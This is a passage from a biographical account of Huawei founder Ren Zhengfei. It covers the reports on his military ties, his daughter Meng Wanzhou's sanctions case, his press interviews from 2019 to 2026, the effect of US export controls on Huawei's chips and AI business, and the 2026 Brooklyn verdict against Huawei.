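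Because Ren said little in public, foreign governments relied on what they could find about his army career. The 2005 RAND report, with its doubtful claim that Ren had run a General Staff academy, was especially influential. Hawes found that it cited only one written source on Huawei, a magazine article by Bruce Gilley, a reporter who had visited the company in 2000. Gilley attributed the claim about the academy to unnamed "company sources". He also reported Huawei's statement that the army accounted for less than 1 percent of its sales, whereas RAND suggested 5 to 6 percent, citing industry experts in Beijing.

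This mattered when Huawei tried to buy American companies. In 2010 it tried to acquire 3Leaf Systems, then withdrew. The legal news site JD Supra connects the episode with concern about Huawei's ties to the Chinese government and military. Hawes says the RAND report was instrumental in blocking two such purchases, through the US government committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks.

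On 8 October 2012 the House of Representatives' intelligence committee published the report that did most damage to Huawei's American business. The committee called Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE threats to national security, and according to Hawes it also relied on RAND for information about Huawei's military links. But much of its complaint was about secrecy. It wrote that Huawei "appears simply unwilling to provide greater details" about its relations with the Chinese government, and it wanted to know what the Communist Party branch inside the company did. The broadcaster PBS, reporting on the findings, described Ren as a former army officer and military technology researcher "who is not fond of the media spotlight". Huawei dismissed the report as rumour and speculation.

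Hawes strongly criticizes the committee, which he thinks had made up its mind beforehand. The chain of sources he describes is thin. But he faults Huawei for its vague denials. Other large private companies in China publish the names and activities of their Party officials, and he sees no reason why Huawei should not. Huawei's Party branch, which Ren does not lead, dates from 1995 and had some 12,000 members in 2007, about 14 percent of the workforce.

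In May 2013, seven months after the House report, Ren took questions from reporters in Wellington, New Zealand. News outlets treated it as his first interview, and Lev-Ram calls it his first public media briefing. He addressed the security concerns and his involvement in the Communist Party, which others had previously discussed on his behalf. In January 2015 he gave an interview on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Such occasions remained unusual. In *By letting staff share Huawei's stock and profit, Ren Zhengfei instils kinship*, Sito describes a press visit to Shenzhen in late February 2019 as the company's first international media outreach in three decades, although Ren had met foreign reporters there the month before.

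## Public statements and present role, 2019–2026

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police, acting on a US warrant, arrested Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver. Her arrest gave Ren a strong reason to meet foreign reporters in January 2019. Five months after the arrest, the US government cut Huawei off from much of the American technology it used. Ren spoke to more journalists in 2019 than in the previous thirty years.

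### The case against Meng Wanzhou

US prosecutors accused Meng of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, a country under American sanctions. The case centred on Skycom, a Hong Kong-registered company that worked mainly in Iran. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020), prosecutors alleged that Huawei moved its Skycom shares in 2007 to a supposedly independent company that Huawei controlled, and then described Skycom as a local business partner. Meng sat on Skycom's board in 2008 and 2009. Skycom's ownership mattered to banks because handling dollar payments for a business in Iran could breach the sanctions. According to the indictment, one multinational bank cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions through the United States between 2010 and 2014.

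Canada detained Meng for nearly three years, mostly under house arrest. In September 2021 she reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the defendant keeps to agreed conditions. She pleaded not guilty but accepted a statement of facts acknowledging that she had told the bank untrue things about Skycom. She then flew home and China released two Canadians, in what Sisak and Neumeister call a prisoner swap. The charges were later dismissed, in 2022 according to MyJoyOnline, and no court ruled on whether she had committed fraud.

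### The round table of 15 January 2019

Ren said little about the case when he met the foreign press six weeks after the arrest. He said he missed his daughter, and he thanked the Canadian judge, the prosecutors and her cellmates. He said he would wait for the evidence before judging whether the Americans had targeted her because she was his child.

Ren mainly wanted to reassure customers. Washington was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, and Polish police had arrested a Huawei employee on suspicion of spying the week before. Huawei published the transcript under the headline "Huawei will never provide government with customer information".

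Joe McDonald of the Associated Press doubted that Huawei could keep such a promise. He asked Ren to suppose that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, wanted information about a foreign country from Huawei. McDonald said Huawei would have no legal way to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

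Ren asked in reply whether he could sell Huawei to McDonald, then said he would rather shut the company down than harm its customers for its own gain. He had already cited a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that no Chinese law requires companies to install backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and said that neither he nor Huawei had ever received a government request for improper information.

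Ren's promise about his own conduct did not really answer McDonald's question about the law. The ministry's statement does not help much either, because a company can hand over data it already holds without building a backdoor. Arjun Kharpal of the business channel CNBC then asked, more concretely, whether Huawei would go to court in China as Apple had when the US government wanted evidence from an iPhone. Ren repeated that Huawei would never harm its customers' interests. He may well have meant it, but a foreign government had no way to enforce the pledge or to find out if Huawei broke it.

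The interviews continued all year. Ren spoke to the BBC, CBS, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, among others. He met Japanese journalists on 18 May and at least nine Chinese news organisations three days later.

### The Entity List

In May 2019 the US government added Huawei to the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell it technology. Google began to withdraw its services from future Huawei phones. The government soon issued a licence that relaxed some of the restrictions for 90 days, but Ren said this did not mean much to Huawei because the company had prepared.

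He explained the preparations in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019). In the early 2000s, he said, Huawei had signed a contract to sell itself to an American company for about $10 billion, but the buyer's new board chair rejected the deal. Huawei's younger executives unanimously opposed seeking another buyer. Ren went along with them and told them Huawei would one day have to "square off against the US" and should get ready. He had expected the United States to act about two years later than it did, and thought Meng's arrest had triggered the action early.

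Ren said that day that growth would slow but that the ban would not make Huawei shrink. He also said that Huawei could manufacture all the high-end chips it needed, but HiSilicon still relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. When a reporter from Financial Weekly asked whether Washington might put pressure on TSMC, Ren told him not to worry too much, since "this is not happening".

A year later, in May 2020, the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Huawei's revenue kept growing through 2020, then fell by about 29 percent in 2021. Ren may have taken the tone he did because he was speaking to worried staff and customers as well as to reporters, but he was wrong about the most important part of the business.

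### Selling businesses and replacing parts

Huawei sold some businesses that it could no longer supply. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group that included more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers. Under new owners, Honor could buy the chips that Huawei could not, so the sale protected Honor's dealers and suppliers. In a farewell speech, Ren urged Honor's staff to compete with Huawei and try to beat it. A year later Huawei sold a business that made servers dependent on Intel processors.

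Ren also changed Huawei's spending priorities. In 2019 he told Chinese reporters that most of the development budget had gone to "Plan A", products that relied on outside suppliers, but that most would now go to the backup, "Plan B". In August 2022 he told staff in an internal article to make survival the company's main goal and to put cash flow and profit ahead of sales. In early 2023 he told an audience of academics that Huawei had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones in three years and had redesigned about 4,000 circuit boards.

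Ren did not cut research spending. In January 2019 he promised to spend more than $100 billion on research and development over five years. Huawei's annual reports show that it spent about CNY 740 billion from 2019 to 2023, or a little over $100 billion, so he kept the promise through the worst years of the sanctions. The company now spends more than $27 billion a year, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026).

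The phone business recovered in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured it. Analysts who took the phone apart judged that SMIC's process was several years behind TSMC's best, but far more advanced than the United States had meant China to have. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was back to CNY 862 billion, close to its 2020 peak of CNY 891 billion. The company has about 208,000 employees.

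Each time the United States tightened its limits on the AI chips that Nvidia, the market leader, could sell to China, Chinese companies had more reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has worked with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers to adapt their models to Ascend.

### What Ren says about AI and chips

In June 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a front-page interview with Ren. He said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind America's. This was more modest and more accurate than his 2019 claim that Huawei could make chips as good as those of US companies. He argued that Huawei could make up for weaker chips by using better mathematics and linking many chips together.

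That approach works because developers can split the training of an AI model among thousands of processors, each of which does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. Fast connections can therefore partly compensate for slow processors. However, a data centre then needs more chips and electricity for the same result, and a manufacturer that is short of chips cannot fill many data centres this way.

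In November 2025 Ren said that American companies were pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most intellectual work, while China concentrated on practical uses of AI. The contrast is oversimplified, since several Chinese developers also say they are aiming for general intelligence, but it describes Huawei's own business fairly well. Huawei sells equipment and software to mines, ports and factories, which do not usually need the largest models.

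In July 2026 Ren backed the "Tau Scaling Law", a proposal to improve chips by making signals move faster instead of shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. For decades the industry had improved chips mainly by making transistors smaller so that more of them fitted on each chip. Chinese factories find this difficult because export controls prevent them from buying the machines that print the smallest features.

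The name presumably comes from the Greek letter τ, which engineers use for the time a circuit takes to respond. In a simple circuit τ = RC, where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuit must store before its voltage changes. Both grow with the length of a wire, so the delay along a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length. Halving the length, for example by stacking parts of a chip, cuts the delay to about a quarter.

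This is sound engineering, and chip designers everywhere already try to shorten wires. It is a "law" only in the sense that Moore's law was one, as a target for an industry. Small transistors still matter, because they also use less power and let a factory get more computing out of each silicon wafer.

### The interview of October 2026

In September 2026 an unsupported rumour spread that Ren had fled, but in October he met two New York Times reporters, Keith Bradsher and Adam Satariano, at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November. Ren asked the reporters to "pass on our thanks" to President Donald Trump, whose first administration had put Huawei on the Entity List. He also told them to share the story of the "Trump Corridor", Huawei executives' name for a gilded hallway in the building.

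The thanks were partly a joke, but Ren had made the serious argument behind them before. In May 2019 he told the Chinese reporters that the ban would hurt Huawei but also push China to develop its electronics industry properly. He now talks differently about American suppliers. In 2019 he said he would keep buying American chips even when his own were cheaper, because Huawei did not want to work alone. Now he says the crackdown turned Huawei into "a company of our own country". He probably meant that Huawei now relies on China for its technology, but foreign officials who suspect it of serving the Chinese state may read the words differently.

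Ren also predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Stan adds that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Matching one H100 would therefore take at least two Ascend 950s, and probably more, because linked chips lose time communicating.

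These figures show how far Huawei has to go, though they do not refute a forecast that has no date. They also show that the shortage of chips is at least as serious a problem as the quality of each chip. Huawei cannot simply order more, because China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

Demand for Huawei's Ascend chips is less of a problem. In the newsletter post *AI* (2026), Parekh lists three ways Chinese AI companies had kept close to their American rivals: they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. The US government and American AI companies moved against all three in November 2026. Chinese developers will now want more Ascend chips, whether or not Huawei can make them.

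### The verdict, and what prosecutors alleged about Ren

Two days before the interview appeared, a federal jury in Brooklyn found Huawei and three subsidiaries guilty on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions covered the trade-secret conspiracy, bank fraud, wire fraud, money laundering and sanctions violations. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering and of conspiring to obstruct justice. The defence had argued that the banks knew about Huawei's business in Iran. According to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026), Judge Ann Donnelly will sentence the companies on 14 September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars.

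Huawei called the convictions "without legal or factual merit" and said that the trade-secret disputes were civil matters, resolved long ago without any finding of wilful misappropriation. In 2017 a civil jury in Seattle found that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's trade secrets, but that it had not done so wilfully and maliciously.

The case had no human defendants by the time it reached the jury. Ren is not a named defendant in the 2020 indictment, which refers to him as "Individual-1", the founder of Huawei, but prosecutors made specific allegations about him.

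The most damaging allegation concerns an engineer at an unnamed American company whose description in the indictment fits Motorola. Ren asked the engineer to join Huawei in about 2000, according to an internal email that prosecutors quote, and the engineer declined. The two met again in China in February 2003. A few weeks later the engineer emailed Ren and another Huawei employee a 50-page specification for a mobile base station, describing it as the document "you asked" for. Every page was marked confidential. If the email is genuine, it suggests that Ren or his colleague had requested the specification, but it does not show which of them asked or whether Ren knew in advance that the engineer would send something secret.

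Prosecutors also alleged that Ren lied to FBI agents who interviewed him in New York in July 2007. By their account, he told the agents that Huawei complied with all US export laws and had not dealt directly with any Iranian company. He said he thought Huawei might have sold equipment to a third party, possibly in Egypt, that then resold it to Iran. He also said that Huawei had "won" the Cisco lawsuit, which had ended in a settlement.

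One of the agents testified at the trial. Law360's *Huawei Founder Played It Cool In FBI Interview, Jury Hears* reports that the former agent recalled Ren suggesting that Huawei had no direct dealings with Iran and respected intellectual property. The testimony supports the prosecutors' account of what Ren said, at least in outline. The jurors did not have to decide whether he knew it was false to convict the company. In her closing argument, the prosecutor Meredith Arfa said that "the tone was set at the top", but the jury rejected the racketeering charge, the broadest version of that theory.

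### Ren and the rotating chairs

Ren is still chief executive at 82, but other people run Huawei from day to day. Xu Zhijun, then one of the rotating chairs, dealt with the American suppliers even during the crisis of May 2019. Xu rang Ren at two or three in the morning to tell him how hard the suppliers were working to get goods ready, and Ren says the news brought him to tears. When asked what the backup chips had cost, Ren said he did not know exactly. He received reports several pages long and gave them only "a general review".

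The same division of roles applies to the AI business. Xu, not Ren, presented Huawei's schedule for new Ascend chips at its annual conference in September 2025. Ren sets out the broad direction in speeches and articles for staff, and he represents Huawei on the most important occasions. In February 2025 he was among the entrepreneurs who spoke at a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Ren also keeps his veto, which none of the rotating chairs has.

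Neither Ren nor Huawei has publicly named a successor. In 2013 Ren told staff that no member of his family would succeed him, but his daughter, Meng Wanzhou, became one of the company's rotating chairs in 2022 and has since had turns leading it.

Huawei could probably manage without a chief executive for some time, since its rotating chairs already do much of what chief executives do at other companies. Ren's authority would be harder to replace, because a new chief executive would not necessarily receive his veto and none of the likely candidates founded the company.
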